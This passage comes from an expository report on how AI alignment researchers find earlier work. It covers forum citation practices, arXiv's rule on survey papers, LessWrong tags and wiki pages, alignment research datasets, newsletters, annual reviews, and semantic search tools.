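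Some academics may avoid citing work that nobody has reviewed. ICLR's second sample review criticizes a submission for relying on a workshop paper, because ICLR had rejected a later version of that paper, in which reviewers had found serious problems. That objection makes sense when an author needs evidence that a claim is true, but it is a bad reason to leave out the source of an idea, since someone can have an idea first without proving it. An author could cite a post for the idea and add that nobody has tested it.

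Posts are also less stable than papers. ICLR doesn't let anyone modify or delete a submission once it enters the permanent record, whereas Turner reorganized his appendix while people were still arguing about it. An academic who cited the first version would have sent readers to a text that differed from the one they had read. Including the date they read the post would remove most of this inconvenience.

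Anonymity also causes a problem when forum authors turn their posts into papers. NeurIPS lets authors submit work already online without citing the public version. ICLR allows a nearly identical version on arXiv if the submission doesn't refer to it explicitly. An author who treats a post the same way will leave it out of the submission and has to remember to cite it after acceptance. If they forget, readers of the paper won't find the post or the references commenters added below it, and no pingback will connect the two.

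### arXiv's rule on survey articles

Forum authors could avoid some of these problems by putting their posts on arXiv, but this has become harder for surveys. arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (October 31, 2025) that its computer-science section would consider review articles only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. The same rule applies to position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new result.

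arXiv explained that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month because language models had made them easy to produce. According to 404 Media, it complained of papers that were "little more than annotated bibliographies". It presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules, since moderators had previously made exceptions for reviews of academic interest, often by researchers they knew. Other subject areas may follow.

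Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested this explanation by running two detectors of AI-written text on reviews and other papers. AI-written text was indeed more common among reviews. But reviews are a small part of what arXiv publishes, and AI-written papers of other kinds outnumbered AI-written reviews by almost six to one. The rule therefore applies to the type of paper with the highest rate but doesn't cover most AI-written papers. It also affects some subjects much more than others. Elazar and Antoniak estimated that Computers and Society, one of arXiv's computer-science categories, could lose half its papers.

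For someone surveying alignment research, the main drawback is delay. ICLR's 2027 schedule allows 12 weeks between the submission deadline and the decision, and a rejected survey has to go through review again elsewhere. Literature reviews date quickly in a fast-moving field. Some authors can use another repository in the meantime. Stanford Libraries, for example, lets Stanford authors publish these papers with a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a document easier to cite. Authors who want peer review can try the journal TMLR, which gives a special certification to exceptionally thorough or insightful surveys.

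They can also publish the survey on LessWrong, where it will be available immediately but academics are less likely to see it. The rule has a similar effect on Alignment Forum posts that argue for a position, so the advice to put suitable posts on arXiv now applies to fewer of them.

A year later, in October 2026, arXiv began limiting everyone to two submissions a month, including any it rejects, according to Avasthi (2026). It had received 40,363 submissions in September, twice as many as two years earlier, and Gault (2026) reported that its moderators were struggling to keep up. Avasthi objected that volunteer moderators' time would now determine how much science enters the record. Few people write more than two surveys a month, so the cap should affect survey authors much less than the rule on peer review.

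Conferences are also limiting submissions. For 2027, ICLR allowed authors who had never published at a major AI conference only one submission, unless a coauthor had done so. This is unlikely to stop a forum author from submitting one paper, but it makes academic publication harder for people who work alone.

### What peer review adds

Unlike a forum post, a peer-reviewed paper is guaranteed a few readers who are supposed to look for problems. A popular post could still get a better check than a conference paper, though an obscure one would get hardly any. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of spotting a missing work, and each reader of a forum post has a 1% chance of knowing the work and mentioning it. If these chances are independent, at least one reviewer will spot the missing work 66% of the time. A post with 200 readers would get the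 reference 87% of the time, but a post with 20 readers only 18% of the time.

Reviewers who find missing prior work can also make authors address it. In the steering dispute, most of the papers that readers suggested stayed in the comments, but conference authors who want their paper accepted have a strong reason to cite such work and explain how their own differs. ICLR also has some of the advantages of a forum. For two weeks, anyone who logs in can comment publicly on a submission under their own name, and the authors can revise it in response.

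The 66% is probably too optimistic, because reviewers' chances aren't independent. Conferences try to assign papers to people in the same area, who tend to know the same literature by the same names. If a paper on steering language models goes to three people who have never read about attribute vectors in image models, the third reviewer adds very little. Reviewers also see only finished work, so like forum commenters they can improve its account of earlier research but can't save its authors any time.

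## Do tags and wiki pages make old posts findable?

Keyword search fails when two authors use different words for the same idea. Someone who has read both posts can fix this by giving them the same tag, a topic label that puts them in one list. LessWrong has let its users do this since 2020. Tags help readers learn about an established topic more than they help authors check whether an idea is new, and they do little to prompt authors to check.

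### How a tag works

The LessWrong team introduced its first tag in March 2020 to help readers manage posts about Covid-19, which by then made up half of all new posts. A month later it opened the system to other subjects. In *[Site Meta] Feature Update*, team member Ruby described a larger aim. Readers should be able to use tags, search, the wiki and pingbacks to find the best old posts and build on them, so that LessWrong wouldn't be a news site whose posts people forget after a week.

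Ruby gave the example of anthropics, the study of what we can infer from the fact that we exist to observe anything, in *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* that July. LessWrong had accumulated 81 posts on the subject over 11 years, some of them very good, but nobody had posted about it for four months, so a newcomer reading the front page would have seen none of them. By August 2026 the anthropics tag contained 309 posts, according to Lightcone Infrastructure's list of LessWrong tags, so people have kept using it.

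At first only moderators could create tags, but any user has been able to since July 2020. Anyone can also apply a tag to any post, including somebody else's. According to the *Tagging FAQ*, applying a tag counts as a vote that it is relevant to the post. Other users can then vote its relevance up or down with the same strength as their karma votes, and the post keeps the tag while the total is positive. For example, if a user with a voting strength of 2 applies a tag, its relevance starts at 2. If a user with a voting strength of 3 then votes it down, the total falls to −1 and the post loses the tag.

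The same totals determine the order of posts on the tag's page, so a popular post that barely touches on the topic doesn't appear first. A commenter on *What norms about tagging should the EA Forum have?* noted that under that forum's Forecasting tag, a forecasting newsletter ranked above a more popular post about grants.

A good ranking needs votes from several people, though. If only one person has voted on each of 100 posts, most of them will be tied. Even in 2020, when enthusiasm for tagging was at its height, one user warned that too few people were voting on relevance. In a February 2026 copy of LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a page of posts about isolating a powerful AI from the outside world, a question about the limits of human working memory ranked 34th, about 20 places above "Information-Theoretic Boxing of Superintelligences". One or two downvotes would probably have removed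 the question from the page.

Votes also favour older posts, which have had longer to collect them. The AI Alignment Forum's page for the "AI" tag listed 3,197 posts in September 2025, and the 15 it ranked as most relevant were all from 2022 or earlier. Some are classics, but a reader who read those 15 to catch up on alignment research would have read nothing from the previous two and a half years.

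### The 2020 tagging drive

In July 2020 the team asked volunteers to tag LessWrong's whole archive. A progress bar on the front page showed how many of the 4,735 posts with more than 25 karma had at least one tag. The bar was full about three weeks later. By late August, users had applied 15,440 tags to 8,022 posts, or just under two per post. They had evidently also tagged about 3,300 posts with 25 karma or less.

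Old posts had more difficulty reaching the 25-karma threshold than new ones. An upvote on the old site had added one point, while by 2020 the average vote added three or four, and the team had not yet recalculated the old scores. A post that 20 people had upvoted in 2010 could fall short, while a new post could pass with eight upvotes. So the drive was most likely to miss the old posts that tags were supposed to make findable. One team member planned to upvote deserving old posts to get them to the threshold. Users also noticed that some old posts with very active comment sections had little karma, and that the most viewed post on the site apparently had a score of four.

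A post needed only one broad tag to count toward the progress bar, so a full bar also didn't mean that every post was easy to find. The "Rationality" tag now covers 5,966 posts, and looking through their titles at ten seconds each would take nearly 17 hours.

In January 2023, *LW Filter Tags* acknowledged that people hadn't reliably applied most tags to the older posts they fitted. If a post lacked a tag, the team couldn't tell whether someone had rejected the tag or nobody had considered it. That made most tags unreliable as training data for the language model the team had just started using to tag new posts. The model applied only the core tags, a few very broad labels such as "AI" and "Practical", because only those had enough reliable examples. Core tags let readers choose what appears on their front page, but they are too broad to help them find a particular idea. By August 2026, 20,017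 posts had the "AI" tag. The team said it might extend automatic tagging to narrower topics, but doesn't seem to have announced that it has.

Old posts often lack tags that were created after they were written, as a participant in *The EA Forum Editing Festival Has Begun* noted. In *PSA*, a 2020 post promoting the tagging system, alignment researcher Abram Demski suggested that whoever creates a tag should immediately search LessWrong for the topic and tag all the relevant results. If everyone did this, new tags would start out nearly complete, at least for posts that used the tagger's search terms.

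The FAQ describes a tag as a curated list for someone interested in the subject. It advises taggers to leave out posts that mention a topic only in passing, and says they needn't tag low-quality ones. Taggers who follow this advice favor precision over recall. That suits a newcomer, who would rather read ten good posts than a hundred mixed ones. An author checking for precedents needs recall, because an obscure, badly written post may still contain the idea. A comment may contain it too. Users can't tag comments, although they can link to a notable one from the tag's page.

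### Overlapping tags and the missing hierarchy

Soon after the launch, a user wanted to add the AI alignment tag to "That Alien Message", a 2008 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky that the user considered part of the AI safety canon. The story already had the AI boxing tag. Because boxing is one approach to AI safety, the user expected the story to appear on the alignment page too. It didn't, and the boxing page had no link to the alignment page.

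Someone replied that the story should get both tags. They argued against a formal hierarchy because most pairs of topics are only "almost hierarchical", so always adding the broader tag to posts with the narrower one would often be wrong. The user mostly agreed but thought that some topics, such as value learning, were entirely within alignment. Another participant suggested having the software add the broader tag and letting users vote it down where it didn't fit. That seems the better default for recall, because readers can skip an irrelevant post in a few seconds but may never find one that is missing the tag.

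LessWrong relied on "See also" links between related pages. Filip Sondej later built an outside tool that arranges the tags into a tree, and announced it in *New tool for exploring EA Forum and LessWrong*.

Overlapping tags cause a similar problem. In 2022 a user posted the question *Why is there no tag for AI alignment or AI safety?* The answer was that "AI" served as the alignment tag, since most of LessWrong's discussion of AI was about alignment, and that the software couldn't make one tag's name an alias for another. Anyone can create a tag, so by August 2026 both existed, "AI Safety" with 99 posts and "AI Alignment" with 8. Another tag was called "AI Safety, AI Alignment, Architecture, Conceptual Framework, Research Proposals". A reader who opened "AI Alignment" could easily conclude that LessWrong had hardly discussed the subject.

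Other duplicates are easier to miss because both lists look complete. "Information theory" appears twice in the 2026 tag list, once with 91 posts and once with 159. Someone who found only the smaller list would see between 36% and 57% of the posts under either tag, depending on how many posts have both.

AO3, a large archive of fan fiction, handles synonyms better. Writers can label their stories however they like, and people called tag wranglers link the variations so that a search for one finds the others. LessWrong's moderators can merge duplicate tags, and the FAQ suggests putting alternative names in a tag's description so that searches for those names find the tag. Both methods work, but only after someone notices the synonyms.

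### Tag pages as wiki entries

LessWrong already had a separate wiki of about 600 pages, which still received around 2,000 page views a day in 2020 although few people were editing it. That September the team copied 573 of its pages, some 266,000 words, to the main site. In the combined system, a page can have an explanation of a concept at the top and a list of tagged posts underneath. Some pages have only the explanation because, according to LessWrong's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki*, several almost identical tags would have made the system less useful. Volunteers then spent dozens of hours merging texts and fixing links, and *Latest and Greatest Wiki-Tag Updates* announced in November that the work was done.

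Users can tag only LessWrong posts, but the written description on a tag page can also link to papers and explain what another field calls the same idea. If the page on activation engineering had listed the image researchers' terms in 2023, its readers would have known what to search for.

These descriptions go out of date unless somebody maintains them, as happened with the boxing page. In April 2020 an editor replaced about 3,000 characters of old text with a short summary, and in September the wiki import brought the old text back. The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* page shows no edits in the following five years. During that time, researchers developed AI control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to get around their safeguards. AI control is closely related to boxing and now has 771 posts, compared with 102 for boxing. Yet the boxing page's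 "See also" links didn't include AI control in February 2026, and neither did the list of subtopics that editors compile by hand on the Alignment Forum's "AI" page in September 2025.

At first, people got little reward for maintaining tags and wiki pages. The team admitted in 2020 that it had no good way to reward taggers, and sent the most active ones a set of five books. In June 2021 it let users vote on wiki edits, so that good ones earned karma, and began showing who had written each part of a page. These changes rewarded editing pages rather than tagging posts, and they weren't enough to get anyone to update the boxing page. In 2024, Gwern suggested in *Multiuser Wiki* that users should also be able to write their own signed entries below the shared one. Writers who want credit for their work might find that more appealing than anonymous maintenance.

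Interest in the system seems to have peaked early. Of the 30 posts listed on LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging* page, 15 are from 2020 and only 6 are more recent, although the list may itself be incomplete.

The wiki's largest recent addition came from Arbital, a website its creators intended as a successor to Wikipedia. They ended the project in 2017, leaving substantial writing on AI alignment and mathematics. In the site's last years nobody could log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all. In February 2025 the LessWrong team, working with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, moved Arbital's public pages and some of its features to LessWrong. The team had been interested in doing this since 2020.

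The move made a lot of earlier work available again, which tagging couldn't have done while the pages wouldn't load. Arbital's explanations of basic alignment concepts are still useful to an author who suspects an idea is old. But pages written before the project ended don't cover later research, so for that readers need the tagged posts or an editor willing to update the page.

### What pingbacks add

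Pingbacks need no volunteers and, unlike descriptions, don't go out of date. Someone who finds one relevant post can follow its links to earlier posts and its pingbacks to later ones, and so trace a whole discussion even if the participants changed their terms.

Readers who follow links can find only the posts those links reach. Suppose ten posts contain the same idea. Six belong to one discussion and link to one another, and the other four belong to a second discussion whose participants had never heard of the first. A reader who starts in the first discussion and follows every link will find six of the ten posts, a recall of 60%.

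But one later post that links to both discussions is enough to join them. A reader of the first could follow a pingback to that post, then follow its link to the second. An author who searches carefully and links to what they find therefore also helps everyone who searches later. A tag could also join the two discussions, if a tagger knew about both and recognized that they shared an idea.

### Do tags make an author look?

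Tags make searching for posts on an established topic much faster. The activation engineering tag had 102 posts in August 2026. Reading the titles would take about 17 minutes, and opening the most promising posts might bring the total to half an hour. Even a selfish author should do this if it has a little over a 5% chance of saving them 10 hours. The search would still cover only forum posts, unless someone had added the relevant papers to the tag's description.

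Earlier work is harder to find for someone writing the imaginary post about catching a lying model with reworded questions, because there is no tag for that idea. The FAQ suggests creating a tag only when there are at least three good posts on a topic, preferably by two or more authors, and this idea had been suggested only once before. The writer could try "Deception", "Honesty", "Truthful AI" and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", which together list up to 369 posts. Reading the titles would take about an hour, and the title of the right post might not mention the test.

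The glitch tokens tag now has 26 posts, but it could hardly have helped Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins find Redwood Research's notes, because glitch tokens didn't have a name yet. Tags are most useful once a community has recognized a topic, and many rediscoveries happen before then.

There is little evidence of how much people use tags and wiki pages. One EA Forum user found the tags there immensely useful for getting up to speed on a topic, but was often frustrated by how many highly relevant posts had no tags, and sometimes spent hours guessing search terms to find them. Nobody seems to have measured what share of the relevant posts LessWrong's tags cover. Someone could do this by choosing 20 narrow tags, searching the site's full text for posts on each topic, and checking how many of the relevant posts have the tag.

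Demski noticed that tagging makes people search, so someone who tags posts on a favourite topic is likely to discover that others have written more about it than they expected. But the person tagging a post is often not its author. Authors can publish without choosing a tag, and moderators or the language model will add a core tag for them.

The frustrated EA Forum user wanted tags to be compulsory, since adding them takes an author less than a minute. That would help later readers, but an author can pick "Deception" from a menu without opening the list of posts with that tag. A suggestion in *How can we improve discussions on the Forum?* is for the site to show authors earlier posts and wiki pages on the same subject while they write, as the programming site Stack Overflow does with questions. Authors would then see possible precedents without having to look for them. Most of the work might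 already be done by then, but the author could still add a link, which would create a pingback.

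## What do datasets and written surveys of the field add?

A few people can make a dataset or survey by searching the whole field, whereas tags depend on many volunteers who each do a little work on posts they happen to read. Other authors can then start from the published list. Several people have made such lists for alignment research, and they are useful but tend to go out of date within a few years.

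### Building the alignment research dataset

Kirchner and colleagues compiled their 2022 collection because the earlier catalogues were out of date, missed relevant sources, and were hard for software to read. Besides the 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints, they gathered 1,326 items from blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries, 494 transcripts, 420 newsletter summaries, 372 papers and reports from outside arXiv, and 23 books. They also included about 28,000 LessWrong posts and, for comparison, 1,679 papers from neighbouring areas of AI and 1,000 on quantum physics. The whole collection contained 53.5 million words.

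Some of this material was very hard to search before. The team transcribed recordings of talks and interviews with speech-to-text software and hired contractors to correct the transcripts, so an author could now find an idea that someone had only mentioned aloud.

To collect preprints, the team started with a 2020 bibliography by Riedel and Deibel, then added papers from two other lists, from the Alignment Newsletter, and from their own searching. So even the automated project depended on people who had already read the literature and written down what was in it.

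To see how the research divided up, the team then used SPECTER, a language model for scientific documents, to turn the title and abstract of each forum post and preprint into an embedding of 768 numbers. Forum posts often have no abstract, so the team used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

The team then grouped the embeddings using k-means. This method places a chosen number of centre points among the embeddings, assigns each article to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its articles, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The team chose five groups and acknowledged that the number was partly subjective. K-means doesn't label the groups, so the team chose labels by looking at who had published most in each group, then checked them against the group's most common words.

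| Cluster | Subject | Articles | Mostly published on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and formal theory | 988 | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | Working out what people want and stopping AI from acting against it | 670 | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | arXiv |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | arXiv |
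| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 | Alignment Forum |

These sizes add up to 3,201, but the two sources supplied only 2,845 articles, so the exact proportions are uncertain. The embeddings may also reflect writing style in addition to topic, which would exaggerate the difference between posts and papers. But the most prolific authors mostly differ between clusters, even though the team gave the model no names, and the most common words fit the labels.

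Those lists also suggest that authors working on language models need a survey most. The five most prolific writers on alignment foundations had 444 articles between them, or up to 45% of the cluster, depending on how many they wrote together. Someone working on foundations can therefore learn about much of the earlier work by following a handful of people. In tool alignment, the top five had at most 13%, so someone working on language models can't rely on this approach, and most of what they need is on arXiv.

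### What the classifier could and couldn't do

The team noticed that the number of alignment preprints in their collection dropped sharply after 2019, while Alignment Forum posts kept increasing. They suspected that their collection was missing recent papers because it relied heavily on a bibliography from 2020. Anyone who assumed that list was complete would have concluded that academics were losing interest in alignment.

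To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier on the embeddings to distinguish the 707 alignment preprints from the 1,679 papers that those preprints cited but that weren't about alignment. They used 80% of these papers for training and the other 20% for testing, where the classifier had an area under the curve of 0.75. This means that it would score a random alignment paper higher than a random non-alignment paper 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

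That was a hard test, because the papers alignment researchers cite are usually close to their own subject. The classifier easily rejected quantum physics papers. It also gave high scores to Alignment Forum posts, though it had been trained only on preprints.

The team then scored papers from arXiv's main AI category and accepted those that scored above 75%, a threshold unrelated to the 0.75 from the test. The threshold doesn't mean that three quarters of the accepted papers were about alignment. About 30% of the classifier's training papers were about alignment, but the share in a general AI category is likely to be much lower, which leaves more room for false positives.

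The classifier added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as people had picked out. Kirchner and colleagues looked at individual papers when they chose the threshold, but they didn't report how many of the accepted ones were relevant. Many could be irrelevant even if the classifier rejects nearly all irrelevant papers. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose that 1,000 of 20,000 papers are about alignment, and that the classifier accepts 25% of those and 2% of the rest. It would accept 250 alignment papers and 380 others, a precision of about 40% and a recall of 25%.

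With those papers included, alignment research on arXiv appeared to be growing as fast as on the Alignment Forum. The classifier was good enough to show that the apparent decline came from an out-of-date list. An author checking whether a particular paper existed would still have had to search elsewhere.

### The dataset after 2022

Volunteers at StampyAI, which runs a website that answers questions about AI risk, took over the dataset. They set up a process to fetch new articles and became more selective about what to include. According to the dataset's description page, *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, it contained 14,271 documents in October 2024, compared with about 41,600 in the original. It had added sources such as the EA Forum and the readings for an introductory course, but now included only selected posts from LessWrong.

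The selection suits the volunteers' main purpose. Stampy's AI Safety Info has been building a chatbot that answers uncommon questions using passages it finds in a database, and a chatbot that explains alignment to newcomers should rely on good sources. For an author checking for precedents, leaving posts out has the same drawback as it does with tags.

The updates to StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* didn't last. In August 2024, its file history showed three contributors and no new data for nine months. In 2026, someone who works on its code wrote that the public copy was out of date, that they had hesitated to update it "for reasons that seem silly now", and that they were the main bottleneck. They hoped to return to it but wouldn't promise to. The code also didn't collect comments.

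They were replying to *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a post by a former quantitative trader who was new to AI safety and couldn't find a good way to search for papers or datasets. The trader had Claude, Anthropic's language model, build a database. Claude started with about 350 papers, collected the roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and read and tagged the 3,000 or so it classified with confidence as being about AI safety. The database now has close to 4,000 papers, and the trader has found it quite helpful for planning new projects.

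One person can now build in about a month the kind of dataset that took a team in 2022. But collecting papers through citations leaves out work that doesn't cite the alignment literature. The work on smiling faces that Alex Turner's critic brought up would have been left out because it came from another field and was years older than most of the papers it would have had to cite. The dataset's creator also admitted that blog posts were underrepresented. When a commenter suggested Anthropic's interpretability site as a source, the creator found that two of its papers were missing.

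The person who maintains the old dataset's code encouraged the newcomer to "steal from it", and the newcomer began using it to add forum posts. A newer project called Scry, described in *Show LW*, takes in thousands of papers, posts and comments every day, so its copy stays current as long as somebody keeps it running.

### Rohin Shah's newsletter

An author can learn from a dataset that a paper exists, but someone who has read the paper can also explain what it adds. Rohin Shah did this for four years in the Alignment Newsletter, which contained summaries of new research and his opinions of it. He started the newsletter as a PhD student at CHAI, an AI safety research centre at Berkeley. In *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective*, Shah (2019) recalled sending the first issue on April 9, 2018, to himself and one test recipient. A year later, the newsletter had 889 subscribers and two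 other writers.

He thought readers should see him as the maintainer of a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers who also sent out a list of changes each week. The spreadsheet was more useful than the weekly emails for finding prior work, because subscribers will have forgotten most of what they read two years ago. It also helped people who never subscribed, since Kirchner and colleagues copied 420 of the summaries into their dataset.

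In the same retrospective, Shah estimated that he had spent 300 to 400 hours on the newsletter that year. He expected it to be worth the time but thought it might not be, because he was very unsure how much it helped researchers. At 350 hours and 889 subscribers, the newsletter would have had to save each subscriber about 24 minutes over the year, beyond the time they spent reading it, to make up for his time. That seems achievable for anyone who would otherwise have read the papers, but much less likely for someone who was only curious.

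The newsletter then became a small organization. By September 2019, the newsletter had eight active summarizers, who could choose to be paid, and a formal application process, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher. Shah still wrote most of the content, according to the EA Forum's wiki page *Alignment Newsletter*, which lists over 2,400 subscribers as of April 2021.

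By then the newsletter was covering less of the field. In *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective*, Shah wrote that he summarized fewer articles per issue than two years earlier, although people were publishing more. His views had settled, and he was choosing articles partly by how well they agreed with his understanding of alignment. He expected other researchers to pick quite a different set, especially of academic papers. This made the newsletter more efficient for readers who shared his views but less useful for checking whether an idea was new, because an author needs to know about earlier work whether or not the person surveying the field finds it interesting.

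In issue 172, posted on the AI Alignment Forum in July 2022, Shah, who had moved to DeepMind, apologized for a long hiatus and said he had been very busy. In April 2026 the latest episode of the audio version, *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, was still issue 173, from July 21, 2022. No one seems to have announced that the newsletter had ended. Paid helpers and a separate publisher evidently weren't enough to keep it going once its main writer had no time.

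### Annual reviews

The pseudonymous writer Larks produced annual reviews, and the 2021 edition, "2021 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison", was for donors as well as researchers. Donors mainly want to know which organizations do good work, while authors want to find the paper or post closest to their own. The review's list of papers can still help authors, and it was one of the bibliographies used for the 2022 dataset.

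The most ambitious current survey is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in an annual series by the research consultancy Arb Research. It has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023, and groups them under roughly 70 research agendas. A typical entry explains what an agenda's supporters hope to achieve, who works on it, who funds it and what its critics think, and lists the past year's papers and posts. Some agendas end up in a "graveyard" of inactive work, which could save a newcomer from trying something others have already given up on.

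Arb Research searched arXiv for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" (which some academics use instead of "alignment") in the title or abstract. The team also went through the papers of about 120 researchers, all Alignment Forum posts, LessWrong's posts on AI and a year of Twitter, and collected more than 3,000 links in total. They used a language model to filter and sort the links, but it systematically left things out, so people went through them again by hand. The team also tried automatic clustering, as in 2022, but was unimpressed by the results.

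They spent only about two hours on each of the 70 entries, or about 140 hours in total, not counting the collecting and editing. They were specialists in almost none of the subjects. To catch mistakes, they asked 10 friends in AI safety to review a draft of about 80 pages, and then 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best.

Some mistakes got through even though the team had used language models for only one simple task at a time and had watched the results closely. A commenter found that all three papers listed for AE Studio, a company working on neglected approaches to alignment, had invented titles, although the links led to real work. A critique listed in the same entry didn't exist, and a language model had obviously made up its placeholder web address. The commenter couldn't tell how many other entries had the same problem. An invented title is fairly harmless to a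 reader who follows a correct link, but an author who copied the title into a related-work section would be citing a paper that doesn't exist.

Someone who had just thought of activation steering would have found some of the related work in the review. It has an entry on activation engineering with 15 outputs and a related one on steering with 4. One of those four steers language models with weight arithmetic, so the reader would learn that people pursue similar goals by editing weights, the connection Dan Hendrycks wanted Turner to discuss. But with a few exceptions, the review covers only work from December 2024 to November 2025. The original task arithmetic paper is older than that, and the work on smiling faces is older still.

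An author would therefore have to read all three editions to cover three years, and would still find little from before 2023. The categories also change between editions. The 2025 edition divides the field into "black-box" and "white-box" methods, while the previous one divided it into control and understanding. In *AI in 2025*, an editorial that grew out of the review, one of the team mentions adding a sprawling new top-level category for research on groups of AI systems. Revising the categories seems sensible in a changing field, but it makes an idea harder to follow from one year to the next.

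The series has lasted partly because a charitable funder, Coefficient Giving, pays for it. The team estimates that the field is growing by around 20% a year. At that rate, 800 links would become about 2,000 in five years. The team expects that compiling the list by hand will eventually stop making sense, even with help from language models, and has considered updating the review continuously instead of annually. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December, but the last one also came out in December.

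Governments support broader surveys. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Yoshua Bengio chairs, has an advisory panel with members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organizations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out what researchers should work on. Both had earlier editions in 2025, and neither depends on one volunteer's free time. But they cover topics as broad as assessing the risk of losing control of AI, so an author is unlikely to learn from them whether someone has already tried to catch a lying model by rewording questions.

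### Should a few people search for everyone?

Even an incomplete survey can change the author's decision. In the invented example, a 3-hour search had a 20% chance of finding something useful, and a selfish author skipped it. Suppose a good survey lets the author check in half an hour but contains only half of what the full search would find, so the chance falls to 10%. The author now expects to save an hour and will look.

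When an author uses a survey, the community's expected gain is about 2.2 hours, after subtracting the half hour spent using it, compared with 2.3 hours for a full search. If a survey took 350 hours to write, it would save that much time once about 160 authors who would otherwise have skipped the search had used it. LessWrong publishes that many posts in about nine days. Many of them aren't about AI, and most authors won't look at a survey, but within a year it could still save as much time as it took to write.

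Paying a few surveyors is also much easier than changing every author's habits. Surveyors have the same incentive problem as authors, since most of the benefit goes to other people, but a funder can solve it with one grant. Surveyors also get faster with practice and learn other fields' vocabulary, as Arb Research did with "steerability". Surveys would especially help beginners, whose searches take much longer.

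The main danger is that authors will treat a survey as complete. Arb Research warns that the omission of a paper or researcher from its review is not strong evidence that they are irrelevant. The team tried to include early-stage ideas but admits that it mostly captured work ready to be written up as a paper. Many forum posts contain rough ideas that no one has developed, and these are the precedents that authors are most likely to miss. An author who finds no precedent in the review might call an idea new more confidently than one who never looked.

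One surveyor's mistake can also affect many readers, as when Neel Nanda's popular guide credited activation patching to the wrong paper. And if everyone learns the field from the same survey, they may adopt its way of dividing up the problems, which would worry anyone who wants newcomers to think independently. Having several surveys would reduce both risks but duplicate some work. Some surveys already overlap. When a postdoc at CHAI posted *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025*, a commenter replied that the commenter's own team had done something similar the year before, in a paper that linked to various earlier overviews.

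Survey writers can make gaps in their coverage easier to see by publishing how they searched. Arb Research gives its search terms and has released the roughly 3,300 links it considered, including those it rejected. An author who knows that image researchers talk about "attribute vectors" can see that the team never searched for that phrase, then spend half an hour searching for it.

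## Can AI search find the prior work an author has missed?

Survey writers can't anticipate every idea, so an author with a new idea still needs a search that starts from it. In 2025 and 2026, LessWrong users built several AI tools that do this for forum posts, and researchers tested similar tools on papers.

An AI search tool could find earlier work that may be relevant, judge whether any of it contains the author's idea, or help the author understand it well enough to explain how the new idea differs. Current tools find work that authors have missed, but they also miss a lot. Their judgments of novelty are less reliable than their searches. Nobody seems to have tested whether authors who use these tools end up understanding the earlier work.

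### How semantic search ranks posts

Semantic search could connect "activation steering" with "attribute vector" because it compares texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers, instead of their words. Developers typically train an embedding model on pairs of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, so that paired texts get similar embeddings and unrelated texts get different ones.

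We can picture each list as an arrow. With two numbers the arrow lies flat on a page, while the models behind the forum tools use a thousand or more. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity,

(a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

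The situate.info prototype, from April 2026, searches about 372,000 documents, including LessWrong posts, 289,721 comments, and 40,289 articles from 173 Substack newsletters. A reader enters a post's address and gets the 100 most similar documents. The builder split each document into passages of about 360 tokens, embedded every passage, and averaged the embeddings into one list of numbers per document.

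Averaging a post's passage embeddings keeps the index small, but it can hide the only relevant passage. Suppose a post has two passages with the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5). An author searches for an idea with the embedding (1, 0), which matches the first passage exactly. But the search uses only the average, so the post scores 0.5 ÷ 0.707, or about 0.71. Another post, with the embedding (0.8, 0.6), ranks higher with a score of 0.8, even though it contains no exact match.

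The problem gets worse as posts get longer. An average LessWrong post would fill about five such passages. If one matches the query perfectly and the other four are unrelated to the query and to one another, the post scores 1/√5, or 0.45. Passages in a real post usually share a subject, so the loss should be smaller. But Redwood Research's notes on glitch tokens, which came at the end of a long technical discussion, are the kind of precedent that averaging would make hard to find.

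*Hierarchical Embeddings for Text Search* also says that embedding whole documents works well for finding similar documents but can't find a particular passage. Ranking each post by its best passage would fix the example, since the exact match would then score 1. But the index would have to hold about five times as many lists, and someone would have to decide where to split each post.

### Three tools for the forums

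One LessWrong user had an idea about training AI to cope with unfamiliar situations, spent a few minutes on what they called hasty Googling, and found nothing. They posted the idea, though they thought it was unlikely to be original. A semantic search could have given them a better answer in about the same time.

The situate.info prototype wouldn't have helped, because it works only from a post that is already online, and its copy of LessWrong stops at April 19, 2026. That copy also leaves out anything with karma below 5. It has about a third as many comments as the fuller copy from the following month, so a precedent in an unpopular comment is probably missing.

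*Semantic search over every LessWrong post* announces a later tool that accepts a pasted draft and returns the most similar posts. The tool checks for new posts every few hours. When its builder pasted in the text of the announcement, the top match was the post announcing situate.info. The creator of situate.info was pleased that they'd had similar ideas, and called the option to search with any text a clear improvement.

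The tool's first reported success was finding an earlier tool of the same kind. This was an easy test, since both posts announce a semantic search engine for LessWrong and a keyword search would probably have connected them too. The match came too late to save the builder any work, but it did lead to a link to the earlier tool.

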